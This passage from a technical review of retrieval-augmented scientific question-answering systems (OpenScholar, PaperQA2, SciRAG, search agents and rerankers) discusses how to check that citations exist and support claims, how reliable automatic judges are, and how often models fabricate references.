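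A system for scientific papers has more reason to abstain, because readers can't check an answer that comes only from the model's memory. The sufficiency test is too lenient for questions that depend on many studies. Passage 2 in the prompt above supports a plausible answer of "yes", so a judge might rate it sufficient even though dozens of other trials are missing. For such questions, the judge should also check whether the passages include a recent pooled analysis or several independent trials.

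### When a passage contradicts what the model learned

A passage may give a different value from the one a model learned in training. Both influence the probability of the next token, and no separate step decides which to trust. In *ClashEval* (2024), Kevin Wu, Eric Wu and James Zou measured which value models tend to follow. For over 1,200 questions on subjects such as drug dosages, they replaced the correct answer in the accompanying text with a wrong one. The six models they tested, including GPT-4o, abandoned a correct answer from memory for the false one in the text more than 60% of the time. The models did so less often when the false value was far from the truth, and more often when they had been unsure of their own answer.

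The model is therefore more likely to detect a large error than a small one. If the correct dose of vitamin D is 25 µg, the model may reject a passage that gives it as 25 mg, but it will probably repeat a dose of 50 µg. The exact rate may differ for current models. Builders generally want the model to rely on the passage, because a new trial may overturn what the model learned. A sensible instruction is to report what the passage states and point out the disagreement, so that the reader can open the paper. Contradictions between two papers are a different problem, because both are in the prompt and the model has to weigh them.

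### OpenScholar's feedback loop

A single search can miss evidence that becomes obviously necessary once there is a draft. Asai and colleagues therefore have the generator review its own work:

1. The model writes a draft from the top passages, with citations.
2. It writes up to three comments on the draft, such as "The answer covers only adults. Add results for children."
3. If a comment calls for missing evidence, the model also writes a search query. OpenScholar retrieves and reranks new passages and adds them to the old ones.
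4. The model revises the answer, dealing with one comment at a time.
5. It checks that every statement that needs a citation has one, and adds any that are missing.

The model writes all its comments on the original draft, which saves time but means it won't comment on any mistakes a revision introduces.

In the previous section's ablation, removing feedback hurt the GPT-4o version on both measures but slightly improved the 8B version's citations. Asai and colleagues conclude that stronger models benefit more from feedback. Another possible explanation is that the 8B model was trained on answers that had already been through the feedback loop, so that it could write better answers without it. Llama 8B without this training scored 49.4 for correctness and 42.3 for citations in the same pipeline, compared with 51.3 and 47.9 for the trained model.

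Revision can also make an answer worse. When the team compared drafts with final answers to select training data, the language model judge preferred the draft about 20% of the time, because the revisions had changed too much or added repetition. Keeping the draft and choosing between the two versions at the end guards against this and takes little extra work.

### PaperQA2 and SciRAG

In PaperQA2, which Michael Skarlinski and colleagues introduced in 2024, the model chooses whether to search for papers, gather evidence from them, follow citations or write the answer, rather than following a fixed sequence. To gather evidence, a language model summarizes each promising passage in relation to the question and scores its relevance. The highest-scoring summaries then go to the generator, much as in DeepEra.

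*SciRAG* (Ding, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) plans the answer before searching in depth. The model writes an outline and a preliminary answer, criticizes the answer, and turns the gaps into new questions. Some of these questions go deeper into one point, and others open separate lines of search that run in parallel. For the vitamin D question, one line might cover children and another might cover daily and monthly doses.

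Each search can also add the papers that a retrieved paper cites and the papers that cite it. This can find a trial whose wording differs from the question's. The model labels parts of each abstract as theory, method, experiment or application, links papers that build on each other, and ranks the papers by how well the resulting chains answer the question. Finally, it merges the results into one answer, starting with the most detailed questions and working up to the broadest.

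The table compares these systems, all using GPT-4o, on the 100 computer science questions. The SciRAG figures come from Ding and colleagues, and the others come from Asai and colleagues.

| System | Correctness | Citation F1 | Cost per question |
|---|---|---|---|
| No retrieval | 45.0 | 0.1 | $0.006 |
| One search | 52.4 | 31.1 | $0.01 |
| OpenScholar | 57.7 | 39.5 | $0.05 |
| PaperQA2 | 45.6 | 48.0 | $0.30 to $2.30 |
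| SciRAG | 69.0 | 34.0 | $0.16 |

PaperQA2 had the best citations but scored only slightly higher for correctness than GPT-4o without retrieval. The comparison may be unfair to PaperQA2. Its developers don't publish their paper collection, so Asai and colleagues gave it open-access PDFs found through OpenScholar's retrieval and Semantic Scholar. This setup excluded paywalled papers and did little to test PaperQA2's own searching.

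SciRAG's 11.3-point lead in correctness is large, but differences in grading may account for part of it. Ding and colleagues' scores for the competing systems are identical to those in the OpenScholar preprint, so they appear to have copied the scores instead of running the systems again. They also give a different cost for OpenScholar with GPT-4o, $0.12 per question, which would make SciRAG a third more expensive rather than three times as expensive.

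Ding and colleagues give two explanations for why SciRAG's citations are weaker than OpenScholar's. The more convincing one is that SciRAG writes summary sentences that draw on several papers without citing any. The other, that OpenScholar used a GPT-4o model trained for citation, can't be right, because Asai and colleagues used the ordinary GPT-4o.

A human evaluation supports the claim that SciRAG's answers have broader coverage. Three annotators rated answers to 30 questions on a scale of 1 to 5. For coverage, SciRAG averaged 4.00, OpenScholar 3.51 and PaperQA2 2.62. OpenScholar scored slightly higher than SciRAG for relevance, 3.63 against 3.49, because SciRAG often added background.

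Planning contributed most to SciRAG's result. Correctness on the computer science questions fell by 16.9 points without the outline, and by about 10 points when the system could search only in sequence or only in parallel. Two levels of follow-up searches raised accuracy on PubMedQA, a set of yes-or-no questions about biomedical research, from 76.2% to 84.1%, but accuracy fell with three and four levels. Ding and colleagues suggest that loosely related papers overwhelmed the model, which is the same problem as setting k too high.

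### Pipelines, whole documents and agents

Another option is to put complete papers into the prompt. If an average trial report fills 20 passages of 300 tokens, 40 reports come to 240,000 tokens, 80 times as many as ten passages. That is too long for both models Meng and colleagues tested, though some others accept a million tokens. The table compares this approach with a fixed pipeline such as OpenScholar and with an agent that decides when to search.

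| | Fixed pipeline | Whole documents | Searching agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost | Low and predictable | Rises with the length of the papers | Varies greatly between questions |
| Coverage | What one or a few searches find | Everything in the chosen papers, nothing from others | Can follow leads from one paper to the next |
| Typical failure | The decisive passage ranks just below the cut-off | The model overlooks a result deep in the text | The agent keeps searching, or follows an early mistake |

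SQuAI provides some evidence on whether to write answers from abstracts or full papers. It splits a question into simpler ones, searches for each, has a model reject irrelevant papers, and writes the answer from the rest. Besrour and colleagues compared it with a single-prompt pipeline on three sets of questions, using a language model to score answers from 0 to 1 for relevance and faithfulness to the sources. When SQuAI wrote from abstracts, its average score was 0.068 to 0.088 higher than the pipeline's. With full papers, the gain was 0.016 to 0.071. Answers from full papers addressed the question better, but the model made less use of the evidence it received. Full text may still be needed for details that abstracts omit.

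Letting an agent open selected documents is a useful compromise. Meng and colleagues tested this on BrowseComp-Plus, which has 830 difficult questions with short answers and a fixed collection of about 100,000 web documents. With SPLADE as the retriever, GLM-4.7-Flash answered 46.6% of the questions correctly from passages and 44.8% from the first 512 tokens of each document. It reached 52.5% when it saw these openings and could request the full text. The questions aren't scientific and each has one definite answer, so the results reflect how well the model finds evidence more than how well it summarizes a literature.

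Agents can be expensive because they don't always stop when they should. Meng and colleagues also tried GPT-5.2, which hit the limit of 100 steps on 354 of the 830 questions. Its accuracy was 45.1% if those count as wrong, and about 79% on the questions it finished. The run cost $1,000 to $2,000, or roughly $1.20 to $2.40 per question.

A time limit can help. In *Rethinking Agentic Search with Pi-Serini*, Hsu, Yang and Lin (2026) gave their agent five minutes per question and told it to answer once 70% of the time had passed. On the same questions, GPT-5.2 reached 70.5% accuracy at about $0.15 per question. The two agents also had different search tools, so the time limit doesn't explain the whole improvement. With GPT-5.5, accuracy rose to 83.1% and the cost to $0.35. DeepSeek-V4-Flash reached 68.1% for about $0.03, less than OpenScholar's cost with GPT-4o, although the two systems answered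 very different questions.

Hsu and colleagues also tracked how many of the documents needed to answer the questions each agent found and used. With GPT-5.5, the search results contained 94.7% of these documents, and the agent saw excerpts from 73.6% and opened or cited 58.9%. With Claude Haiku 4.5, the search results contained 94.1%, but the agent saw excerpts from only 58.2% and answered 54.8% of the questions correctly. Each search could return up to 1,000 documents, which makes a high share in the results easier to reach. The weaker agent mostly had trouble choosing what to read and using it.

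An agent's early mistake can also misdirect its later searches. Suppose it has to identify the enzyme that activates vitamin D and then find trials in people with a particular variant of the enzyme's gene. If it names CYP24A1 instead of CYP27B1, every later search will be about the wrong gene. *MedHopper* (Taktashov, Biziukova and colleagues, 2026) limits this risk by allowing at most three intermediate steps and rejecting vague intermediate answers such as "gene". If the final answer fails a check, the system tries up to three new search queries. It matched the expected answer exactly on 55% of 1,000 biomedical questions, compared with 43% for the team's earlier system. These questions were based on Wikipedia, whose articles are easier to search than scientific papers.

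### Whether an agent still needs a reranker

Tests with open models suggest that a separate reranker helps even when an agent can correct a poor search by trying another. In Meng and colleagues' tests, gpt-oss-20b answered 57.2% of the BrowseComp-Plus questions correctly with BM25 alone. Accuracy rose to 68.9% when a reranker with 3 billion parameters chose the best five of 50 candidates after each search. The average number of searches fell from 31.0 to 27.6, because the agent found what it needed sooner.

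Reranking can also be a better use of computation than more reasoning. *Rerank Before You Reason* tested gpt-oss-120b on the same questions with different amounts of reasoning. The times are averages measured while many questions ran in parallel.

| Reasoning effort | Candidates reranked per search | Accuracy | Seconds per question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medium | None | 40.4% | 9.0 |
| Medium | 20 | 54.0% | 16.3 |
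| Medium | 50 | 58.0% | 60.0 |
| High | None | 51.2% | 184.7 |
| High | 50 | 63.4% | 150.7 |

With 20 reranked candidates, gpt-oss-120b at medium reasoning effort was more accurate and 11 times faster than at high effort without reranking. It reranked the candidates itself by sorting them as a list, but a small model provides most of the benefit. At high effort, gpt-oss-20b's score rose from 41.4% to 56.0% when it reranked 50 candidates itself, and to 52.9% when the 0.6-billion-parameter Qwen3 cross-encoder reranked them.

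The reranker has to suit the agent's queries, which often look like web searches, with keywords and quotation marks. Meng and colleagues found that Rank1, a reranker that reasons before it scores, had no clear advantage over simpler models. In one case it treated the separate keywords "radiation" and "protein" as a single concept and so misjudged a passage. Turning the agent's keywords into an ordinary question before retrieval and reranking improved the results.

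Ranking passages one at a time can also fill the agent's limited context with repetitive passages. *Training Documents Reranker with Search Rubrics for Deep Research Agent* gives the example of a search for depression treatments that returns two documents on psychotherapy and none on self-help. The paper's 8-billion-parameter reranker learns to choose a set of documents that covers the question without redundancy, favoring authoritative and up-to-date sources. Agents using it averaged 60.1 on four research benchmarks, compared with 57.5 for the next-best reranker, and needed fewer searches.

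Using a full agent as the reranker is harder to justify. In *Bringing Agentic Search to Earth Observation Data Discovery* (2026), two language models ranked datasets somewhat better when they could look up papers and search the web first. But this cost 5 to 10 times as much as having them rank the candidates directly, and took minutes instead of seconds.

The main evidence against a separate reranker comes from Hsu and colleagues, whose GPT-5.5 agent reached 83.1% with BM25 alone. The agent did some of a reranker's work by paging through long lists of results and choosing which documents to open. They didn't test it with a reranker, so how much one would add is unknown. Each search initially showed the agent only five excerpts, and about a fifth of the necessary documents appeared in its results but never among the excerpts it saw. A reranker could move some of these into the top five. Smaller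 agents gain more than ten percentage points from a reranker, which is reason enough to keep one.

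## Checking that sources exist and support the sentences that cite them

After the generator writes an answer, it makes sense to check first that each cited source exists, because software can do most of that work with little effort. Checking that a source supports the sentence citing it requires reading the source.

### Looking up the reference

In OpenScholar, each citation is a passage number, so the existence check only has to reject numbers that aren't on the list. Systems that write out references themselves need a proper lookup:

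1. Resolve the identifier. This may be a PubMed number, a web address or a DOI, the permanent code that publishers give an article.
2. Compare the title, authors and year in the record with those in the reference.
3. If the identifier leads nowhere or to a different paper, search for the title. The paper may be real and the number wrong. A title with no match in several databases is probably fabricated.

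Checking that a source supports the sentence citing it is easy to skip, because a working link looks like proof. In *OpenBioRQ*, Jeong (2026) checked 4,863 citations from AI agents answering open biomedical questions and found that only 0.7% of the identifiers failed to resolve. Of the citations that did resolve, a language model judged that 15.9% didn't support their claims, and a judge from a different model family put the share at 10.6%. For example, one agent reported that a vaccine was about 91% effective against COVID-19 and cited PubMed number 34407296, which belongs to an eye study that never mentions a vaccine. The efficacy figure was roughly right, and the agent named the right trial.

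The comparison should tolerate small differences. *CiteCheck* (2026) sorts references into exact matches, minor errors and major errors. A year off by one or two is a minor error because the paper is still recognizable, while an identifier that points to a different paper is a major one. Preprints cause many disputes because a preprint and its journal version have separate DOIs. In *BibTeX Citation Hallucinations in Scientific Publishing Agents* (2026), a language model and a person agreed on 80.4% of 521 reference fields. Cohen's κ, which measures agreement beyond chance and equals 1 when agreement is perfect, was 0.67. It rose to 0.84 when the fields for publication type and DOI were excluded.

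A language model can't replace looking up references in a database. In *The Provenance Gap in Clinical AI* (2026), model judges without database access scored how well referenced a text looked, not whether its references were real. The judges agreed with one another slightly less than would be expected by chance.

### Web addresses that apparently never existed

A dead web link is harder to interpret because the page may have existed once. In *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents*, Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch (2026) tried to separate invented addresses from outdated ones. Their software requested each address and looked up those that failed in the Wayback Machine, a public archive of web pages. They call a failed address stale if the archive has a copy and hallucinated if it doesn't.

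They first tested ten systems on DRBench, a set of 100 research questions in Chinese and English. Eight were models that search once, and two were research agents.

| System | Type | Addresses | Did not resolve | Apparently never existed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Single search | 641 | 7.8% | 3.0% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Single search | 1,735 | 8.5% | 3.2% |
| OpenAI Deep Research | Agent | 4,121 | 10.1% | 3.5% |
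| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Single search | 2,433 | 5.4% | 4.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Single search | 1,609 | 5.9% | 4.8% |
| GPT-4.1 | Single search | 336 | 5.4% | 5.4% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | Single search | 296 | 7.4% | 7.4% |
| GPT-4o mini Search | Single search | 402 | 8.7% | 8.7% |
| GPT-4o Search | Single search | 387 | 8.8% | 8.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro Deep Research | Agent | 11,309 | 18.5% | 13.3% |

Taken together, 10.7% of the agents' addresses apparently never existed, compared with 4.8% for single searches. This difference comes from Gemini's agent, which supplied 73% of the agents' addresses. OpenAI's agent did better than six of the eight single-search models. Gemini's agent also gave about 113 addresses per question, so its average report contained about 15 that apparently never existed. (The study's abstract mentions 53,090 addresses for this set, but the ten systems' counts add up to 23,269.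 The larger number seems to include systems that the team left out of the analysis.)

The other set, ExpertQA, has 2,177 questions from 32 fields. Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.1 produced 168,021 URLs for these questions, and 8.2% did not resolve, including both stale and invented ones. The rate ranged from 5.4% in business to 11.4% in theology. In medicine, it was 17.4% for Claude, 7.1% for GPT-5.1 and 5.3% for Gemini. The team took the URLs from the source lists that each company's search tool returns, so some may be pages that a model found but didn't cite.

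#### What a missing archive copy proves

The archive test labels a dead link as hallucinated if the Wayback Machine has no copy of the page, but the Wayback Machine has not saved every page. Suppose 100 links are dead, 50 that once worked and 50 that were invented, and the archive has copies of 80% of the real pages. The test then labels 60 links as hallucinated, including ten that were real. Recent pages and files behind a login are especially likely to be missing from the archive.

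Rao and colleagues describe their hallucination rates as lower bounds, but gaps in the archive raise these rates. Other errors lower them. Some websites return an ordinary page for any address, even an invented one. An invented address on such a site may pass the first check, or it may look stale because the archive holds a copy of the page.

#### Letting the model check its own links

Rao and colleagues also released urlhealth, a tool that a model can use to check addresses while it works on an answer and replace any that fail. They tried it on 435 of the ExpertQA questions. The share of addresses that did not resolve fell from 16.0% to 0.6% for GPT-5.1, from 6.1% to 0.1% for Gemini and from 4.9% to 0.8% for Claude.

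These results are good but slightly overstated, because the tool counts an address as broken only if the server returns a "not found" error. It labels other failures, including nonexistent domain names, as "unknown", and 10% to 20% of the addresses got that label. Most of these probably work, since many journal publishers block automated requests. When the team opened 600 unknown addresses from the original answers in a real browser, 11% were dead. At that rate, another 1% to 2% of the addresses in the corrected answers would be dead. The study also lists 1.8% of GPT-5.1's proposed addresses as likely inventions, which is hard to reconcile with the 0.6% figure unless the model dropped some of them before it finished.

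The tool also depends on the model acting on its warnings. GPT-5 nano, a small model, kept producing links that the tool had already flagged, and 7.5% of the links in its final answers were still broken. Rao and colleagues suggest restricting models to links they have visited, which would prevent the problem in the same way that OpenScholar's passage numbers do.

### Testing whether a passage supports a claim

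To check support, a system splits the answer into claims, pairs each claim with the passage it cites, and judges whether the passage entails the claim. A passage entails a claim if anyone who accepts the passage must also accept the claim. Otherwise, the passage either contradicts the claim or doesn't contain enough information to settle it.

Splitting sentences into separate claims matters because a cited source may support only some of them. For example, "Daily vitamin D prevented infections in healthy adults and is safe in pregnancy" might cite a trial that supports only the first half. In an example from *MedFact* (2025), a claim recommends meditation, yoga and deep breathing for stress, but the evidence mentions only meditation. Language models labeled the claim "supported" when the correct label was "partially supported". Checking each method separately would have shown that the evidence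 didn't cover yoga or deep breathing.

Each claim also has to make sense alone, so "It had no effect in children" becomes "Daily vitamin D had no effect on respiratory infections in children". Splitting a sentence too finely causes other errors. If "vitamin D reduced infections in deficient adults" becomes "vitamin D reduced infections" and "some participants were deficient", a passage may support both parts without supporting the original sentence.

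The judge should read the whole passage. Goo, Kim and colleagues (2026) warn in *Evaluating and Guarding Citation Faithfulness in Agentic Scientific Synthesis* that cutting passages short can multiply the apparent rate of unsupported citations, because the supporting line may be near the end.

A cited source must support the claim, not just cover the same topic. *Do You Need a Frontier Model as a Citation Verifier?* (2026) gives the example of a sentence that cites a calculus textbook for the claim that a Taylor series is a finite sum. The textbook covers Taylor series but defines them as infinite sums. A reranker could reasonably score the page highly, but a support check should reject the citation.

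### Citation recall, precision and F1

Citation recall is the share of statements needing a source whose citations support them. Citation precision is the share of citations that are relevant and needed. Suppose an answer about vitamin D makes five statements that need a source and contains six citations:

| Statement | What the cited passages contain | Supported? | Relevant and needed citations |
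|---|---|---|---|
| A winter trial found fewer infections with daily vitamin D | Passage 1 gives this result | Yes | 1 of 1 |
| Daily doses had an effect and monthly doses did not | Passage 2 covers daily doses, Passage 3 monthly ones | Yes | 2 of 2 |
| The nursing home trial lasted a year | Passage 4 gives the length, Passage 5 is about fractures | Yes | 1 of 2 |
| Supplements prevent colds in children | Passage 6 is about adults | No | 0 of 1 |
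| Side effects were rare | No citation | No | None |

citation recall = 3/5 = 0.60

citation precision = 4/6 = 0.67

F1 = 2 × recall × precision / (recall + precision) = 0.63

F1 stays close to the lower of precision and recall, so an answer needs both to be high to get a high F1. If only the first statement had a citation, precision would be 1.00 and recall 0.20. Their ordinary average would be 0.60, but F1 would be 0.33.

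Asai and colleagues count a citation as needed if removing it would weaken the support for the statement. When two trials report the same finding, this rule makes each look unnecessary, because the other still supports the statement. It is better to accept any citation that supports the whole statement by itself, especially in medicine, where a second trial is valuable.

Precision and recall scores from different papers are often not comparable. *Deep Research, Shallow Evaluation* (Hwang, Naik and colleagues, 2026) describes a test that counts a citation as precise even if the source only partly supports the sentence, and that can give half credit when only the source's title is available. Other papers use "recall" and "precision" for agreement with a fixed list of correct citations, without testing entailment.

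### How far to trust an automatic judge

The judge may be an entailment model, trained on pairs of texts labeled for support or contradiction, or a general language model given instructions. *Med-V1* (Jin, Fang and colleagues, 2026) compared several judges on 14,274 pairs of biomedical claims and articles. Large models, from Llama 3.3 70B to GPT-5, averaged 72% to 74% accuracy. A model with 3 billion parameters rose from about 51% to 73% after training on 1.5 million synthetic examples, so a larger judge is not necessarily more accurate.

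Part of the problem is that people disagree too. Jin and colleagues had three annotators with biomedical training rate 100 other pairs on a five-point scale and then settle on consensus ratings. Their individual ratings matched the consensus on 54, 57 and 69 pairs. With the ratings grouped into support, neutral and contradiction, they matched on 73, 75 and 78.

Studies of whole answers find similar agreement. In computer science, Hwang and colleagues' experts agreed with a Gemini judge 69% of the time on whether a claim had full support and 75% of the time on individual citations. When they disagreed, the judge was usually more lenient. *Who is the Agent to Blame?* (Hirsch, Wan and colleagues, 2026) reports 76% agreement between automatic and human labels on 50 sentences. An older medical study, *How well do LLMs cite relevant medical references?* (2024), found 88% agreement with a consensus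 of three doctors.

Agreement between model judges and people can vary greatly with the task and the choice of judge. In *Verified Misguidance* (2026), GPT-4o mini reached κ values of 0.79 to 0.88 against human annotators on five citation classification tasks. *When Retrieval Helps and Distracts* (2026) used 100 biomedical outputs, chosen to include many difficult ones, and found low agreement among two students and two model judges. One model judge rarely gave the same verdict as either student.

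#### One set of answers, many error rates

Goo and colleagues ran five judges on the same answers from scientific research systems. The measured share of unsupported citations ranged from about 3% to about 18%, depending only on the judge. They also tested the judges on 208 pairs from SciFact that people had labeled:

| Judge | Supported claims accepted | Unsupported claims rejected |
|---|---|---|
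| AttrScore-3B | 90% | 54% |
| OpenScholar's citation judge | 50% | 92% |
| GPT-4o | 46% | 92% |
| RAGAS | 30% | 96% |
| DeBERTa entailment model | 25% | 97% |

The judges differ mainly in how much evidence they require. When Goo and colleagues adjusted the thresholds of AttrScore, GPT-4o and DeBERTa to catch the same share of unsupported claims, all three performed about equally well. But the percentages in the table can't apply directly to generated answers, because a judge that accepted only 25% of supported citations would flag most of an answer, and the strictest one flagged at most 18%. Generated sentences probably follow their passages more closely than SciFact's claims do.

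Even a fairly good judge raises many false alarms when most citations are sound. Suppose 10 of 100 citations are unsupported, and the judge catches eight of them but also rejects nine of the 90 good ones. It reports an error rate of 17%, and more than half of its flags are wrong. A builder who knows the judge's error rates from a hand-labeled sample can correct the total:

true rate = (flagged share − false alarm rate) / (catch rate − false alarm rate) = (0.17 − 0.10) / (0.80 − 0.10) = 0.10

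This corrects the average but not the individual flags. On 300 cited sentences, three of Goo and colleagues' judges largely agreed on which citations were supported, but another judge accepted 60% to 80% of the citations that one judge flagged.

#### Choosing a threshold with a known catch rate

Goo and colleagues propose setting the threshold from n citations that people have labeled unsupported. The judge gives each one a support score, and the builder sorts the scores from lowest to highest and uses the k-th as the threshold, where

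k = (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up

and α is the share of unsupported citations that the builder is willing to miss. With 99 labeled examples and α = 0.10, k is 90. A new unsupported citation is equally likely to land in any of the 100 positions among the 99 known scores, so it has a 90% chance of scoring at or below the threshold.

The argument holds only if new errors resemble the labeled ones. Goo and colleagues first set the threshold using unrelated passages from the right paper, which are easy to reject. That threshold was meant to catch 90% of errors but caught only 37% of SciFact's unsupported claims. The labeled examples should therefore come from the system's own answers, although a person will then usually have to review more citations.

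### Errors that judges tend to miss

The hardest errors change one detail and leave the rest of the sentence intact:

| Detail | What the passage supports | What the answer claims |
|---|---|---|
| Population | Fewer infections in deficient adults | Fewer infections in adults |
| Dose | 25 µg a day | 50 µg a day |
| Direction | Low vitamin D went with more infections | Low vitamin D went with fewer infections |
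| Cause | People with more vitamin D had fewer infections | Taking vitamin D prevents infections |

*Small LLMs for Biomedical Claim Verification* (2026) found that both GPT-4o and a smaller trained model failed on negations and on whether a correlation was positive or negative. GPT-4o also used its own knowledge when the supplied evidence was insufficient. For example, it marked "Statins increase blood cholesterol" as refuted, although the evidence neither supported nor refuted the claim. A model that does this when checking citations may approve a true sentence that the cited source doesn't support.

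*Detection and Interpretability Analysis of Quotation Errors by Large Language Models* (2026) notes that a value such as 75 nmol/liter can also mislead a judge if the source uses a different unit. For the form of vitamin D that doctors usually measure in blood, 75 nmol/liter equals 30 ng/mL, so a sentence can agree with its source even if the numbers differ, or conflict with it despite using the same number.

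There is less direct evidence on causal claims. In the preliminary study *Medical Causal Hypothesis Verification with Large Language Models* (2026), models were sometimes good at recognizing true causal relationships but consistently had trouble rejecting unsupported ones. The models had to provide their own references, so the result may not apply to a judge that receives the passage. A sensible precaution is to have the judge list the population, dose, comparison, outcome and study design for both the claim and the passage before giving a verdict.

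### Citing while writing or afterwards

A model can cite passages as it writes, or write first and add the citations in a second pass. *Generation-Time vs. Post-hoc Citation* (Saxena, Padia and colleagues, 2025) compared the two approaches, mostly using Llama 3.1 8B. Human evaluators found that the cited sources backed every claim in 78% of answers when citations were added afterwards, and in 69% when the model cited as it wrote. But these averages include methods without retrieval, and the two approaches used different techniques in some of the tests.

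On the scientific test set, adding citations afterwards scored 26% for correct citations, and citing while writing scored 27%. These scores measure agreement with a list of expected citations, so a valid alternative source counts as an error. Some of the other figures are hard to interpret. For one general set, Saxena and colleagues report 94% correctness and 27% coverage for citing while writing, which is impossible under the definitions they give.

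For a system with a fixed set of passages, it seems best to cite while writing and check afterwards. A model that writes a sentence from a specific passage is more likely to stay within what the passage supports. If it adds all the citations later, it can write from memory and then look for passages that seem to match. A later check is still useful for finding gaps. OpenScholar uses one to add missing citations, though it doesn't delete sentences that lack support.

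### Repairing a citation that fails

Hirsch and colleagues distinguish statements that the evidence doesn't support from those that lack a citation or cite only part of the evidence they need. The last two kinds need added citations but no rewording.

If the citation points to the wrong passage, the right one may already be in the prompt. Goo and colleagues tested ways to find it on 1,375 questions about research papers. BM25 ranked the correct passage first 69% of the time, and two Gemma models did so 74% and 76% of the time. BM25 is free to run, but it can't distinguish passages that support a claim from those that contradict it, because both use much the same words. The judge therefore has to approve the new passage before the system changes the citation. But in real answers, most claims that were truly unsupported had no supporting passage anywhere in the prompt.

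The system can then delete the sentence or search for a source. Deleting the two unsupported statements from the earlier example would raise citation recall from 0.60 to 1.00 and F1 from 0.63 to 0.89 without improving the remaining text. It would also remove the only mention of side effects, which may have been correct and important. Because judges wrongly flag some sentences, automatic deletion also removes good ones. Goo and colleagues instead mark such citations as unverified and leave the sentence for a person to review.

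Searching for a source to support an unsupported sentence keeps the information but can introduce bias. A search for "vitamin D prevents colds in children" favors papers that agree with the sentence. It is safer to search for trials of vitamin D in children and rewrite the sentence to fit their results, whether or not they support the original claim. If the search finds nothing, the answer should state that the evidence is missing or omit the claim.

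Citation repairs should do more than raise an automatic score. *DS@GT ARC at CheckThat! 2026* (2026) describes a system that writes fact-checking articles and uses fixed rules to correct citation formats and fill in missing citations. According to the paper, this step is meant to improve the automatic score and doesn't check whether the evidence supports the sentence.

### Why a supported sentence can still be false

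A support check tests whether the cited passage backs the sentence, so it can't catch errors in the passage itself. If the passage gives a wrong dose, a sentence that repeats that dose is fully supported. Similarly, an accurate summary of a badly run trial may still be misleading.

Goo and colleagues compared their judge's verdicts with the labels in PubMedQA, which record whether each study answers its research question with yes or no. The verdicts had almost no relation to the labels (κ = 0.02), as one would expect from a judge that tests whether a source supports a sentence, not whether the study's answer was yes or no. One trial can fully support "vitamin D prevented infections" while another fully supports "vitamin D did not prevent infections". An answer that cites only one of those trials can have a citation recall and precision of 1.00 and still mislead the reader about the evidence.

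## How far grounding reduces fabricated and unsupported claims

Having a model cite only passages it has received almost eliminates fabricated references. Unsupported claims also become less common, but many remain, and in some medical tests retrieval has made answers less accurate.

### Fabricated references

Asai and colleagues counted how many nonexistent papers models cited when answering computer science and biomedical questions. They asked models without retrieval to write an answer and list the titles of the papers cited, then checked whether each title existed.

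| System | Papers cited per answer, computer science | Nonexistent | Papers cited per answer, biomedicine | Nonexistent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, no retrieval | 5.74 | 78.7% | 5.24 | 94.8% |
| Llama 3.1 70B, no retrieval | 6.14 | 78.1% | 6.98 | 96.6% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, no retrieval | 5.20 | 92.1% | 5.58 | 97.6% |
| OpenScholar 8B | 9.65 | 0% | 6.25 | 0% |

In biomedicine, GPT-4o cited about one real paper for every four answers, while OpenScholar cited more than six per answer. (The preprint's abstract puts GPT-4o's rate at 78% to 90%, and Nature Asia repeats that range, but the detailed results go up to 94.8%.)

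OpenScholar has zero fabricated citations because it can cite only passages it has received. A much weaker generator with the same restriction would also score zero. The restriction covers only numbered citations, so the generator could still name a nonexistent trial in its text, and a check of the cited papers wouldn't catch it.

The baselines are less certain because GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 date from 2024. Seifi and Seyfi (2026), in *Hallucination Rate of Peer-Reviewed Citations Generated by Large Language Models*, tested newer models in March 2026 with search turned off. They asked each model for ten references from 2020 or later on each of ten topics in neurocritical care (the intensive care of patients with brain injuries) and told it not to invent any. Two specialists looked up all 300 references without knowing which model had written them.

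| Model | Any error | Major error or fabrication | Complete fabrication |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 23% | 10% | 8% |
| GPT-5.3 | 69% | 44% | 27% |
| Grok-4 | 73% | 66% | 50% |

These rates are well below GPT-4o's 94.8%, but the two studies define fabrication differently. Asai and colleagues counted a paper as invented if its title didn't exist. Seifi and Seyfi classed a wrong title as a major error rather than a fabrication if the reference otherwise matched a real paper. Judged by title alone, GPT-5.3's rate would probably be between 27% and 44%. Broad clinical topics may also be easier than the specialized questions in OpenScholar's test, so only part of the drop probably reflects better models.

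Fabrication rates varied greatly by topic. Grok-4 invented none of its references on raised pressure in the skull and nine out of ten on brain monitoring. Since each model gave only ten replies, the gap between GPT-5.3 and Grok-4 could be due to chance. A missing identifier was a useful but unreliable warning sign. Of the fabricated references, 54% had no DOI or PubMed number, compared with 26% of the others, but DeepSeek-V3 supplied an identifier for all eight references it fabricated.

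Letting a model search greatly reduces fabrication, even when it can write references freely. *How well do LLMs cite relevant medical references?* found that models without web access gave valid web addresses only 40% to 70% of the time. Stanford HAI, Stanford University's AI institute, reports that the problem disappeared in the version of GPT-4 that searched first. Jeong contrasts the 0.7% of broken identifiers from biomedical agents, mentioned in the previous section, with a 2026 study of mathematical writing in which almost 54% of references were fabricated. Much of the difference may be because Jeong's agents could query ten biomedical databases and other tools, including PubMed.

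Search doesn't always prevent fabrication this well. All the systems in Rao and colleagues' main test could search, yet 3% to 13% of the web addresses the systems gave apparently never existed.

### Support for OpenScholar's citations

OpenScholar was much worse at citing papers that supported its sentences than at citing papers that exist. The table gives citation F1 on questions that draw on several papers.

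| System | Computer science (100 questions) | Three fields (108) | Biomedicine (1,451) | Neuroscience (1,308) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, no retrieval | 0.1 | 0.7 | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| GPT-4o, one search | 31.1 | 31.5 | 36.3 | 21.9 |
| OpenScholar with GPT-4o | 39.5 | 37.5 | 51.5 | 43.5 |
| OpenScholar 8B | 47.9 | 42.8 | 50.8 | 56.8 |
| OpenScholar with Llama 3.1 70B | 45.9 | 54.7 | 55.9 | 63.1 |

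The scores without retrieval are close to zero partly because most of the cited papers didn't exist. When a paper did exist, the judge saw only its abstract, which usually didn't support the sentence that cited it. OpenScholar had an advantage because the judge saw the passage it cited.

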